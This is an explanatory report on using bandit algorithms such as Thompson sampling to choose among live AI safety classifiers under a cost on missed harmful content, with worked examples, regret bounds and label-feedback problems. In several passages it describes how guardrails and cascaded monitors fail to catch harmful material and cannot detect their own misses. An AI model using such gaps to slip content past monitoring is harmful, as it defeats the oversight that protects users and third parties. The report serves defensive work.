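# Choosing among deployed safety classifiers with bandit methods when trying a bad one causes harm

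## Safety classifiers and the problem of choosing among them

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model that reads a request to an AI system, or the system's response, and decides whether the content is harmful and whether to block it. Operators can choose from many classifiers, but usually cannot tell beforehand which will do best on their own traffic. They can find out by letting several candidates take turns on live requests and shifting traffic towards those that do better. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, and they have a large body of theory on how fast a good algorithm can find the best option. In most of that theory, a bad option wastes a little money or time, whereas a bad safety classifier lets harmful material through. As of December 2026, no published work describes a bandit algorithm choosing among safety classifiers on live traffic under a limit on harm,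 so much of the relevant theory comes from bandit problems in general.

### Two kinds of error

A guardrail sits beside the model that chats or completes tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* distinguishes input guards from output guards. An input guard screens the user's prompt for problems such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). An output guard screens the model's answer, and can catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Some products use both. The comparison is undated, and Artificial Analysis made it in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which publishes its own guardrails.

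The classifier can let harmful content through, which is a miss, or block benign content, which is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign items that it blocks. Many classifiers produce a score and block whatever scores above a threshold, so an operator can lower the threshold to reduce misses, but this increases false alarms.

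How far to go in that direction depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it added separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and hand them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes these classifiers as deliberately cautious and says they trigger in under 5% of sessions. In biology, they blocked almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. A retrained classifier later handed over about 85% fewer biology-related requests in the company's own tests. Misses can also delay a product. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive,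 Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved.

Safety classifiers differ considerably in which error they tend to make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. It puts seven public safety benchmarks into one format, in which a classifier either flags an item or doesn't. Each benchmark contributes 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful. The items include jailbreak prompts, toxic dialogue and benign questions that sound dangerous. Six general-purpose language models, four dedicated guardrails and three reference models classified the same items.

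Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. These error rates barely changed across repeated runs with different random seeds, so random sampling does not explain the results. The dedicated guardrails raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but on the six benchmarks that fit their purpose, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tests 18 guardrails on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses, also reports very different trade-offs between the two errors.

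### What an error costs

To compare candidates that err in opposite directions, an operator needs a common unit. Hu uses the expected cost of a request, counted in false alarms:

R = (1 − π) · false-alarm rate + π · λ · miss rate

Here π is the share of all traffic that is harmful, and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. A request is benign with probability 1 − π, and blocking it incurs a loss of 1. It is harmful with probability π, and letting it through incurs a loss of λ. Correct decisions incur no loss. Because λ is a ratio, it depends on what happens to a blocked user as well as on what happens after a miss. Sending that user to a weaker model does less harm than refusing the request, so each false alarm matters less and λ is larger.

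The running example uses three of Hu's models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, because each beats the others on some trade-off. They are small, older general-purpose models acting as classifiers under a common prompt, and an operator in late 2026 would have better options. Suppose that 5% of traffic is harmful. The error rates in the table below are Hu's, and the other figures were calculated from them for this report.

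| Candidate | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms per 1,000 requests | Misses per 1,000 requests | R at λ = 2 | R at λ = 10 | R at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.272 | 0.075 | 258 | 3.8 | 0.266 | 0.296 | **0.333** |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.151 | 0.261 | 143 | 13.1 | 0.170 | **0.274** | 0.404 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.098 | 0.541 | 93 | 27.1 | **0.147** | 0.364 | 0.634 |

If one miss counts as much as λ false alarms, the loss per request is 0.0931 + 0.02705λ for OLMo, 0.1435 + 0.01305λ for Qwen, and 0.2584 + 0.00375λ for Gemma. Setting these equal in pairs shows that OLMo has the lowest loss when λ is below about 3.6, Qwen when it is between about 3.6 and 12.4, and Gemma when it is higher.

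Blocking nothing has a loss of 0.05λ, which is lower than that of any of the three candidates until λ reaches about 3.9. An operator who gives misses so little weight that OLMo is the best of the three would do better still with no classifier. In the example, OLMo is mostly the weak candidate that a selection method has to identify and stop using.

The example omits three models because including them would leave little to choose. Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest model in the study, would have the lowest loss for every λ from about 3.8 to 136. Two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, each beat Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo on both error rates.

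### Why a test set does not settle it

The operator cannot choose a classifier just by putting the known error rates into the cost formula, because those rates describe the test set and the operator needs the rates for its own traffic.

Prevalence is the most obvious gap. Half of Hu's items are harmful, and on that mixture Gemma has the best accuracy of the three, then Qwen, then OLMo. At 5% prevalence, with both kinds of error still counted equally, the order is reversed. Real traffic is much closer to 5% than to half. Roughly 7% of prompts are toxic in ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts to a public chatbot that Artificial Analysis included in its comparison. *TWGuard* (2026), on a guardrail for Taiwan, reports 7.2% unsafe items in a data pool that kept its natural balance. Even the difference between 5% and 7% can change the choice. At λ = 10, the best candidate changes from Qwen to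 Gemma once prevalence passes about 6.1%, so an operator would have to know its own prevalence to within about a percentage point.

Exposure to harmful content also depends on how often users ask for each kind. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) weights benchmark failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs in real conversations. Models had comparable refusal rates on sexual content and on violence and extremism, but the estimated exposure to sexual content was about ten times as high because users ask for it far more often.

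Hu's results for the separate benchmarks make the same difficulty concrete. OLMo misses 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a set of prompt-response pairs covering many kinds of harm, and only 16% of those in XSTest, which consists of hand-written prompts. At 5% prevalence and λ = 10, the running example has a different winner depending on which benchmark the traffic resembles:

- Gemma is the cheapest on BeaverTails, on Ethics (moral judgements about actions) and, by a hair, on ToxiChat (offensive dialogue).
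- Qwen is the cheapest on Aegis (prompts and interactions sorted by type of harm) and on ToxiGen (statements about social groups).
- OLMo is the cheapest on XSTest and on WildGuard (prompts that include jailbreaks).

Qwen wins on the pooled rates but on only two of the seven benchmarks. Each benchmark has about 100 items of each kind, so a measured rate can easily be off by five percentage points. Some of the benchmark wins are therefore noise, which is another reason not to rely on them.

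Summary scores can also hide large differences between classifiers. The usual one, F1, combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their own classifier with seven other models on their own benchmark. One of these, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, almost matched theirs on requests, with an F1 of 88.5% against 88.8%. They then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. At that limit, their classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful requests. DeepSeek caught 46.6%, because its scores bunch near 0 and 1 and leave little room to adjust the threshold. Developers have reason to pick a comparison that flatters their product, but these developers advise users to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, rather than rely on the published results. They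 also found that many models scored above 95% F1 on several public benchmarks, which makes those benchmarks less useful for distinguishing good classifiers.

A classifier's measured error rates also depend on the accuracy of the benchmark's labels and on details of the prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) audits its own guardrail's apparent misses on public benchmarks and concludes that 77% were benign items that annotators had wrongly marked as harmful. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt, OLMo's miss rate on Ethics fell from 80% to 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the policy had much less effect and left the direction of error unchanged in 11 of 12 tests.

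A test set is still good for ruling out hopeless candidates. For the rest, the operator needs evidence from its own traffic.

### The bandit problem

The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must decide which to play, learning about a machine only by playing it. Here the arms are K candidate classifiers. For each request, an algorithm called the selector picks one candidate, the live candidate, whose decision takes effect. The selector then observes the outcome and chooses again. In the basic problem, it does not observe how the other candidates would have performed.

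That restriction means a selector must balance exploitation (using the candidate that looks best so far) against exploration (using another one to find out whether it is better). A selector that only exploits can get stuck with a worse candidate. If Qwen misses two harmful requests early on by bad luck, its average cost will look high, and a selector that never uses it again can't correct that estimate. A selector that explores too much keeps sending requests to candidates that, given the results so far, are probably worse. Algorithms strike this balance differently. Thompson sampling, for example, keeps a probability distribution over each candidate's average cost, draws one value at random from each distribution, and uses the candidate with the lowest value.

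The standard measure of success is regret, the total shortfall against always using the best candidate:

Regret(T) = Σₖ Δₖ · Nₖ(T)

T is the horizon, the number of requests over which the operator counts regret. Nₖ(T) is the number of those requests sent to candidate k, and the gap Δₖ is how much more loss candidate k incurs per request than the best candidate. At 5% prevalence and λ = 10, Qwen is the best, so its gap is zero, while Gemma's is 0.022 and OLMo's is 0.090. A selector that always splits traffic evenly has an average regret of 0.037 per request, which over 100,000 requests is equivalent to about 3,700 false alarms. Its regret is linear, so it doubles when traffic doubles.

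One improvement is to try each candidate on 1,000 requests and then commit to the one with the lowest average loss. Expected regret then grows more slowly with the horizon, but still linearly, because the chance of committing to the wrong classifier stays the same however long the horizon is. Suppose reviewers later establish the true label of every request, which in practice they cannot. The trial phase then adds about 112 to the regret. Misses are rare and each counts for ten, so the observed averages are very noisy. After 1,000 requests each, there is roughly a 30% chance that Gemma has a lower average loss than Qwen, and committing to Gemma for the remaining 97,000 requests adds about 2,100 more regret. Each would need about 16,000 requests for the gap between them to reach twice its standard error.

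Better algorithms never stop exploring, but they explore less as evidence builds up. Their regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of requests, T, so the average loss per request shrinks towards zero. If regret grows with the square root of T, a hundred times the traffic brings ten times the regret. Logarithmic regret grows even more slowly, and going from 10,000 requests to 100,000 adds about as much regret as going from 1,000 to 10,000. When the gaps between candidates are fixed, no algorithm that does well whichever candidate is best can achieve slower than logarithmic growth.

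These guarantees apply to a total, so a selector can meet them despite a bad start. When a shop uses a bandit algorithm to choose between two page layouts, a bad start means some lost sales for the shop itself. When a selector tries out a safety classifier, that classifier makes real decisions about real content. For every 1,000 requests that the selector sends to OLMo while learning that it is weak, about 27 harmful items get through, compared with 13 for Qwen and 4 for Gemma. A false alarm affects the user, but a miss may harm someone who never used the system, such as the target of a scam or harassment, and better screening of later requests does not help that person.

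## Thompson sampling over candidate classifiers

*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) traces the method to a 1933 paper by William Thompson on medical trials, where doctors want to learn which treatment works better while giving as many patients as possible the better one. The method remained obscure until about 2010, when several studies found that it often matched or beat the leading alternative. A selector that uses it needs only a few counts per candidate and a source of random numbers.

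### The algorithm

In the simplest version, the selector marks each decision as right or wrong and tries to find the candidate with the highest accuracy, the share of requests it classifies correctly. These accuracies are unknown, so the selector represents each one with a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1, usually a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every accuracy is equally likely. A candidate that starts there and makes r right and s wrong decisions has the distribution Beta(1 + r, 1 + s), which narrows as labels accumulate.

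For each request, the selector does the following:

1. It draws one number at random from each candidate's belief.
2. It makes the candidate with the highest draw the live candidate.
3. When the true label arrives, it adds one to that candidate's r or s. The other beliefs stay as they are.

Suppose candidate A was right on 18 of 20 labelled items and candidate B on 4 of 5. With flat priors, the beliefs about their accuracy are Beta(19, 3), with a mean of 0.86, and Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 0.71. The belief about B is more than twice as wide, so despite its lower mean, B gets the higher draw, and therefore the request, about 20% of the time. If B's next labelled decision is right, its share of requests rises to about 25%, and if it is wrong, the share falls to about 8%. With ten times the evidence and the same success rates (180 of 200 against 40 of 50), B would get only about 3% of requests.

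Thompson sampling gives each candidate a share of traffic equal to the probability, under current beliefs, that it is the best. A good candidate with an unlucky start still receives some requests and can recover, while a bad one receives fewer as the evidence against it grows. An operator could start from test-set counts instead of flat priors, but if the test set misrepresents the traffic, the selector will need many live labels to outweigh those counts.

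### Confidence bounds and random exploration

Upper-confidence-bound rules score each candidate by the highest accuracy that is plausible given its record, then choose the candidate with the highest score. The standard version, UCB1, adds √(2 log t / n) to the observed accuracy, where t is the number of the current request and n is the number of times the candidate has gone live. In the example, this gives about 1.47 for A and 1.94 for B, so UCB1 picks B. Both scores exceed 1, the highest possible accuracy, because the bounds are loose when data are scarce. Because UCB1 is deterministic, it also tends to keep choosing the same candidate until a new label arrives, whereas Thompson sampling continues to spread requests across candidates while it waits.

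Epsilon-greedy rules are simpler still. The selector picks a candidate at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise uses the one with the best record. With ε at 10%, B would get 5% of requests. *FlexiFlow* (2026), on switching between machine-learning models, notes that the operator fixes ε in advance, whereas Thompson sampling adjusts exploration as results come in. A fixed rate also makes regret grow linearly with the number of requests. In the running example, at λ = 10, choosing at random one time in ten would add regret equivalent to about 370 false alarms per 100,000 requests, however much data the selector already had.

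### Why regret grows slowly

With K candidates and accuracy as the goal, two standard bounds hold for the expected regret of Thompson sampling:

Regret(T) ≤ C · Σₖ (log T) / Δₖ

Regret(T) ≤ C · √(K · T · log T)

The sum covers the candidates that are worse than the best, Δₖ is the gap in accuracy, and C is a constant that may differ between the two bounds. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) extend a 2017 proof by Agrawal and Goyal to get a more general result that includes both bounds as a special case.

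In the proof, a weaker candidate can have the highest draw because its record overstates its performance or because its draw lands well above its record. Both errors shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the candidate's number of labels. Once n reaches a certain multiple of (log T)/Δₖ², either error is so unlikely to reach a third of the gap Δₖ that such errors add only a constant number of requests over the whole horizon.

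In the remaining case, the best candidate's draw is low. Let p be the probability that this draw exceeds a threshold just below the candidate's true accuracy. Then weaker candidates are chosen for this reason at most (1 − p)/p times as often as the best candidate is chosen. Each time the best candidate is chosen, it gets another label, and these labels push p towards 1, so low draws become rarer. Altogether, a weaker candidate handles on the order of (log T)/Δₖ² requests, and each adds Δₖ to the expected regret, which gives the first bound.

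That bound divides by the gap between candidates, so it becomes useless when two are almost equal, even though choosing the worse one then adds little regret. The second bound avoids this. Candidates with a gap below some cut-off d add at most d · T to the regret in total, and the others add on the order of K(log T)/d. The two amounts are equal when d = √(K(log T)/T), and their sum is then on the order of √(K · T · log T).

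The constant in the logarithmic bound could be improved. Qu and colleagues show that Thompson sampling acts as if it were minimising the squared expected shortfall on the next request plus a term for the remaining uncertainty about which option is better. In a two-option simulation, a policy they computed by dynamic programming had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling.

The bounds also assume that the mix of requests stays fixed and that every decision immediately gets a correct label. Because C is unspecified, an operator can't use the bounds to predict how many errors a selector will make in its first week.

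### A test with real classifiers

Kher and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence for selecting safety classifiers this way. Two of their seven datasets concern content moderation. Their selector looks for the candidate with the highest utility:

U = accuracy − w · fairness gap − query cost

The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in the share of items the candidate flags. The operator chooses w, the weight on that gap (λ in the original notation, but λ means miss cost here). The query cost of using the candidate is in the same units as accuracy. For each candidate, the selector draws an accuracy and each group's flag rate, calculates U, and uses the candidate with the highest U. It can update the flag rates immediately because they depend only on the candidate's decision, but it can't update the accuracy until it has the true label.

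If p_min is the smaller group's share of requests, the general bound is

Regret(T) ≤ C · [(1 + w/√p_min) · √(K · T · log T) + √((w/√p_min + w²/p_min) · T · (log T)^3.5)]

With w = 0, only the standard bound remains. Otherwise regret depends on the size of the smallest group, because only a fraction p_min of a candidate's requests can be used to estimate its flag rate on that group. The last term arises because chance differences between groups can make a fair candidate look unfair, which delays its selection. This term becomes negligible only with a very large number of candidates. At 50,000 requests, the paper's condition requires about 385 candidates. Kher and colleagues tested the dependence on group size by reducing the smaller group's share of requests from half to 1%. Regret rose as the bound predicts, apart from a small dip on two datasets.

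Four of the datasets come from banking and census records, and the candidates on each are 18 trained classifiers. On another, the candidates are 16 language models that guess people's occupations from their biographies. For toxicity detection, the candidates are 56 language models that judged 2,000 online comments, half of which mention Black people and half White people. For hate speech, the candidates are ten groups of human annotators, each deciding by majority vote. Each run draws 50,000 items at random from the stored data, and the results are averages over 10,000 runs. The table shows the results for the two moderation tasks when only accuracy counts.

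| Selection rule | Toxicity: regret per request | Toxicity: extra errors in 50,000 requests | Hate speech: regret per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 16.73% | 8,400 | 4.14% |
| UCB1 | 4.93% | 2,500 | 1.92% |
| Always the best record so far | 4.15% | 2,100 | 1.20% |
| Epsilon-greedy (10%) | 2.41% | 1,200 | 0.92% |
| Bayes-UCB | 2.23% | 1,100 | 0.86% |
| Thompson sampling | **1.95%** | **970** | **0.77%** |

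Bayes-UCB uses the same posterior distributions as Thompson sampling but takes a high percentile of each instead of a random draw. Across all seven datasets, with regret measured on accuracy alone and then on fairness alone, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret in 12 of 14 comparisons and was within 0.1 percentage points of the lowest in the other two. On another dataset, when the most useful classifier became more expensive than the others, Thompson sampling used the second most useful one for 93% of the last 25,000 requests.

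The toxicity result is less impressive for safety than it looks. Only 29.4% of the comments are toxic, so a model that never flags anything is right 70.6% of the time. Four of the 56 models match that score, and the best reaches 72.2%. The average is about 55%, and many models do worse than a coin toss. Taking turns performs badly largely because it keeps using these weak models. They also explain much of epsilon-greedy's regret, since its random picks alone account for about 1.7 of the 2.4 percentage points. An operator who has already ruled out the weakest models would gain much less from switching to Thompson sampling.

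Adding fairness makes this worse, because a model that flags nothing treats both groups identically and so has a fairness gap of zero. Once w exceeds about 0.3, the four models that appear to flag nothing have the highest utility of all 56, and a selector that works perfectly will converge on them. The regret bound doesn't cover that case, because the proof assumes the best candidate flags between 1% and 99% of each group's items.

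### When other rules do better

Thompson sampling needs many requests to tell apart the classifiers in a large pool. After 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 requests, epsilon-greedy had lower regret than Thompson sampling for most values of w on the toxicity and hate-speech datasets and one of the census datasets. With 56 candidates, 2,500 requests is about 45 each, too few to distinguish models that differ by a point or two.

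Long label delays can also remove Thompson sampling's advantage. Kher and colleagues simulated average delays of 10 to 10,000 requests. At delays of up to 1,000 requests, Thompson sampling's accuracy regret rose by at most 0.05 percentage points. On toxicity, however, always using the candidate with the best record did better than Thompson sampling for most values of w once the delay reached 100 requests. They suggest that waiting for labels forces this rule to explore.

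An operator's shortlist will probably contain a few decent candidates, and the evidence for Thompson sampling in that case is mixed. Kher and colleagues drew random sets of three or five from the 18 classifiers on three datasets. Thompson sampling did best when a set included a deliberately biased classifier, because it soon stopped choosing that classifier. Without one, epsilon-greedy or Bayes-UCB often had lower regret, since random exploration adds little regret when every candidate is nearly as good as the best.

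The hardest case resembles the running example, with three classifiers, each the best for some trade-off. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret on all three datasets when only accuracy counted. Across the full range of w, it had the lowest regret for 72% of values on one dataset, but only 21% and 14% on the other two. All the rules did well on those two, so the differences were small.

These runs replay stored decisions on items with known labels, so they show how the rules behave under the theory's assumptions. Live guardrail traffic also has missing labels, shifting content and attackers.

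### Separate beliefs about the two errors

Accuracy weights a miss and a false alarm equally, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. At 5% prevalence, Hu's error rates imply an accuracy of 88.0% for OLMo, 84.4% for Qwen and 73.8% for Gemma, while blocking nothing would score 95%. Of the three classifiers, Thompson sampling on accuracy would therefore converge on OLMo, which misses twice as many harmful items as Qwen. The guarantee that regret grows slowly would still hold, because it concerns regret measured in accuracy. At λ = 10, staying with OLMo instead of Qwen adds a loss equivalent to about 9,000 false alarms per 100,000 requests.

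To avoid this, the selector can keep two beliefs about each candidate:

- Miss rate: Beta(1 + misses, 1 + harmful items blocked)
- False-alarm rate: Beta(1 + false alarms, 1 + benign items let through)

On each request, the selector draws a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for every candidate from its current distributions, uses them to compute R, and deploys the candidate with the lowest R. When the label arrives, the selector updates the distribution for that candidate's miss rate if the item was harmful, or for its false-alarm rate if it was not. Prevalence is the same for all candidates, so the selector can estimate it using labels from all of them. The operator still has to choose λ.

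Suppose each candidate in the running example has handled 1,000 requests with known labels and made about the expected number of errors. Qwen would have missed 13 of 50 harmful requests and blocked 143 of 950 benign ones. At λ = 10, the selector would send roughly 74% of the next requests to Qwen, 24% to Gemma and 2% to OLMo. Almost nine-tenths of the variance in Qwen's sampled loss comes from its miss rate, so more benign traffic would do little to reduce it.

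Kher and colleagues use a similar method for fairness measures that depend on the true label. They keep a separate belief for each combination of group and label, which for a single group reduces to the two error rates. For rewards with several possible values, they use one belief over all the values. A selector could do the same with three outcomes: a correct decision, a false alarm and a miss. This is simpler, but unlike separate error rates, it makes a candidate look worse than it is if that candidate happens to receive more than its share of harmful items. Kher and colleagues' regret theorem covers accuracy minus a fairness gap, so it doesn't directly apply to a selector that uses the cost formula with separate beliefs.

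### Searches that harm nobody

Some guardrail developers use similar methods before deployment, when a bad trial wastes only computing time. In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025), O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues at the guardrail developer DynamoAI use Thompson sampling to merge guard models, which means combining the parameters of several trained classifiers into one.

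The search keeps a Beta distribution for each model's weight in the mixture. In each round, it draws the weights, scales them to sum to one, merges the models and measures the F1 score on validation data. A high score shifts the distributions of the models that contributed most toward larger weights. The search runs for up to 50 rounds on at most six models. With the best merging method, going from one round to 50 raised F1 by 0.55 to 0.77 points on three benchmarks. The merged model averaged 90.8 across seven public benchmarks, and the best single model averaged 90.5.

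This offline search keeps only the best merged model it finds, so its total performance along the way doesn't matter, and trying a terrible model does no harm. A live selector causes harm each time it tries a bad classifier, so regret is a sensible measure for live selection but a poor one for offline search.

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, automates a different choice, that of guardrail settings for one language model. This small student project combined four optional safety instructions with three settings of a harmfulness filter, and tested all 48 combinations on 50 malware prompts, 50 jailbreaks and 50 benign prompts. Optuna, an open-source tuning tool, then searched the same combinations with 24 trials on 30 prompts each, followed by a full test of the best five. It found settings about as good as the best from the complete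 search. Abdulkadir reports that this took roughly a tenth as many evaluations, but with the final tests included, it is closer to a fifth, or 1,470 prompt runs instead of 7,200.

The project also shows how an automatic search can optimise the wrong thing. One classifier was used both to filter responses and to measure whether the guardrail had worked, so the search could not detect that classifier's mistakes. The measured jailbreak success rate stayed at 88% or higher in the reported results, even with the filter on. The filter's "strict" setting blocked less than its "mild" one because it required a higher harm score before blocking a response. A live selector that took its labels from one of its own candidates would also be unable to detect that candidate's mistakes.

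### Choosing a classifier for each request

The selectors described so far look for one candidate to handle all traffic. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that basic Thompson sampling pools all queries, so its estimates converge to each model's average accuracy. That average hides useful differences, such as the winner changing from one of Hu's benchmarks to another. A selector that recognised the kind of request might do better than any single candidate.

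To save computing time, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, choose for each text between two guardrails from Meta, Llama-Guard-3-1B and the larger, slower Llama-Guard-3-8B. They ran both on a labelled training set and marked the items that the small model got wrong and the large one got right. They then trained a small neural network, the router, to recognise such items from the small model's internal representation of the text. The router sends the items it recognises to the large model and leaves the rest to the small one.

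SafeRoute achieved an average F1 score of 0.755 over six benchmarks while sending 19.7% of items to the large model. The small model alone scored 0.672, and using the large model for everything scored about the same as SafeRoute. Sending the items the small model was unsure about was a less effective way to choose which ones the large model should handle, because a model's uncertainty doesn't indicate whether another model would do better.

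The combined score again doesn't separate false alarms from misses. Most of SafeRoute's gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of harmful items caught changed by no more than about four percentage points on any benchmark, and it fell slightly on two of the six. An operator who cares mainly about misses would gain little from this router. Reducing misses would require training labels that give more weight to harmful items that only the large model catches.

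On one benchmark, a perfect router would have reached an F1 of 0.815, compared with SafeRoute's 0.731, while using the large model for only 5.3% of items. Lee and colleagues prove that the extra loss compared with perfect routing is at most M · √(probability of a wrong routing decision), where M measures how much the two models' losses typically differ. Because of the square root, halving this bound requires a fourfold reduction in routing errors.

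SafeRoute does no live exploration, because its training data contain both models' answers and the true label for every item. As with test sets in general, these data may not represent the requests the router will face, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the router may choose badly in that case.

A selector could instead learn a routing rule from live traffic. This is a contextual bandit problem because the selector sees features of the request before it chooses. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, trained a router for general language models this way. They had recorded results for all the models, but in each training step they revealed only the result of the model the router chose. Across eight tasks, their router averaged a score of 70.8%, compared with 60.6% for the better of two routers trained on all the results, at half the monetary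 cost. The routers also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, but it does show that a router can learn useful distinctions from partial results.

The scarcity of harmful examples makes this harder for safety classifiers. If 5% of requests are harmful and split evenly into seven kinds, 1,000 labelled requests contain only about seven harmful examples of each kind, and these are divided among the candidates. Estimating a separate miss rate for each kind as precisely as the overall rate would require roughly seven times as many labelled requests.

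## Which labels the selector gets, and when

Thompson sampling updates its estimates when a true label arrives, but a guardrail in live use doesn't produce true labels. A person or another system has to determine whether each decision was right, and for most requests this never happens.

### What an operator sees after each decision

When a candidate blocks a harmless request, the user notices and may complain or appeal, so false alarms often get reported. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, for instance, discusses a false alarm by Claude Fable 5's filters. Reviewers can also check a queue of blocked items, but when an input guard blocks a prompt, the model never writes an answer, so they must judge the request alone.

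When a candidate lets a request through, the selector usually gets no label. A user who wanted something harmful has received it and has no reason to report it. The miss surfaces only if a victim complains, someone traces an incident back to the system, or the operator searches its own records.

Operators tend to direct extra checks at content that already looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes only those it flags to a more accurate one. This saves computing time, and the first classifier can flag liberally because a flag alone doesn't cause a refusal. But the second classifier's verdicts can reveal only the first one's false alarms, because the exchanges the first one misses never reach the second.

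Sometimes there is no record to search. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated the chats. A setting meant for internal use had turned off logging as well as blocking, so finding harmful chats later required going back to the raw transcripts. Other operators keep no conversations for some business customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for such customers that flags misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. It looks for misuse spread across many requests, where no single request may deserve the label "harmful".

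The available labels therefore come from human review, user reports, incident reports and stronger models. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, mentions human reviews both to audit automated systems and to decide edge cases. These sources reveal the two kinds of error at different rates, which can reverse the ranking of the classifiers. Suppose users report 20% of false alarms and somebody reports 1% of misses. In the running example at λ = 10, the reported loss per 1,000 requests is then about 21 for OLMo, 30 for Qwen and 52 for Gemma. A selector that does not correct for these reporting rates will converge on OLMo, which has the highest true loss of the three.

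### The apple-tasting problem

Learning theorists study one-sided feedback as the apple-tasting problem, named after a worker who must decide from an apple's appearance whether to taste it. In each of T rounds, an item arrives and the learner predicts 0 or 1. The learner sees the true label only if it predicted 1, so it discovers a false positive immediately but never sees its false negatives.

Helmbold and colleagues, who introduced the problem in the 1990s, found a way to convert algorithms that need every label into algorithms for apple tasting. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the resulting bound. If the original deterministic algorithm makes at most M₊ wrong predictions of 1 and M₋ wrong predictions of 0, the converted one makes at most this many mistakes on average:

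M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

The second term comes from looking for hidden mistakes. Suppose that whenever the original algorithm would predict 0, the learner predicts 1 anyway with probability p. This adds at most pT wrong predictions of 1. About 1/p hidden mistakes occur for each one the learner discovers, so about M₋/p occur in total. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T · M₋). With 100,000 rounds and ten mistakes of each kind, the bound is 2,010 mistakes, compared with 20 when the learner sees every label.

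Raman and colleagues also show when such a cost is unavoidable. If one of the learner's candidate rules is always right, the lowest achievable number of mistakes stays constant, grows like √T or grows linearly, depending on the set of rules. The √T case doesn't occur with full labels. It arises under apple tasting when, for example, exactly one kind of item out of infinitely many has the label 1. A learner with full labels finds that item after one mistake, but under apple tasting it learns nothing when it predicts 0. If every kind of item but one has the label 1, one mistake is enough in both settings.

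The problem is easy when the list of candidates is finite and includes a perfect one. The learner can predict 1 whenever any remaining candidate does, and every mistake then eliminates at least one candidate. But all real guardrails make errors, and without a perfect rule the best achievable regret grows roughly like √T. Raman and colleagues prove that it lies between √(L · T/8) and 3√(L · T · log T), where L is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when one rule is perfect and every label is visible. For K candidates, L is at most log₂ K.

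The learner needs to choose at random when to check, because an opponent can work out which items a deterministic learner will leave unchecked. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) compares the two kinds of learner on problems where mistakes grow like √T. If even the best rule makes about √T mistakes, a randomised learner's total grows no faster than √(T log T), while a deterministic learner's grows like T^(3/4). *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) finds that even when the learner can choose the order of the items, regret over n items still grows roughly like √n if no rule is perfect.

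In *Apple Tasting Revisited*, Grant and Leslie (2021) apply Thompson sampling to a version of the problem in which the probability of the label 1 depends on d features of the item. The two errors can have different losses, as misses and false alarms do here. The algorithm draws feature weights from its current posterior distribution and makes the prediction with the lower expected loss under those weights. Its regret, averaged over the prior, is at most on the order of √(d · T · log T). The best earlier bound for a confidence-bound method on this problem grew with d² instead of √d.

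### Which decision reveals the label

A spam filter gets its labels from the mail it lets through, because recipients see that mail and can report it. A bank that investigates suspicious card payments gets labels from the payments it flags. A guardrail can resemble either one. If reviewers check everything it blocks and nothing it passes, only the blocked items get labels. If it screens posts on a public platform whose readers report abuse, the posts it passes may get labels too. In a private conversation between a user and a model, passing a message reveals very little about its correct label.

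It matters whether blocking or passing content reveals the label, because the selector can only get more labels by making that decision more often. Blocking more content to get labels causes false alarms, while passing more lets suspicious content through.

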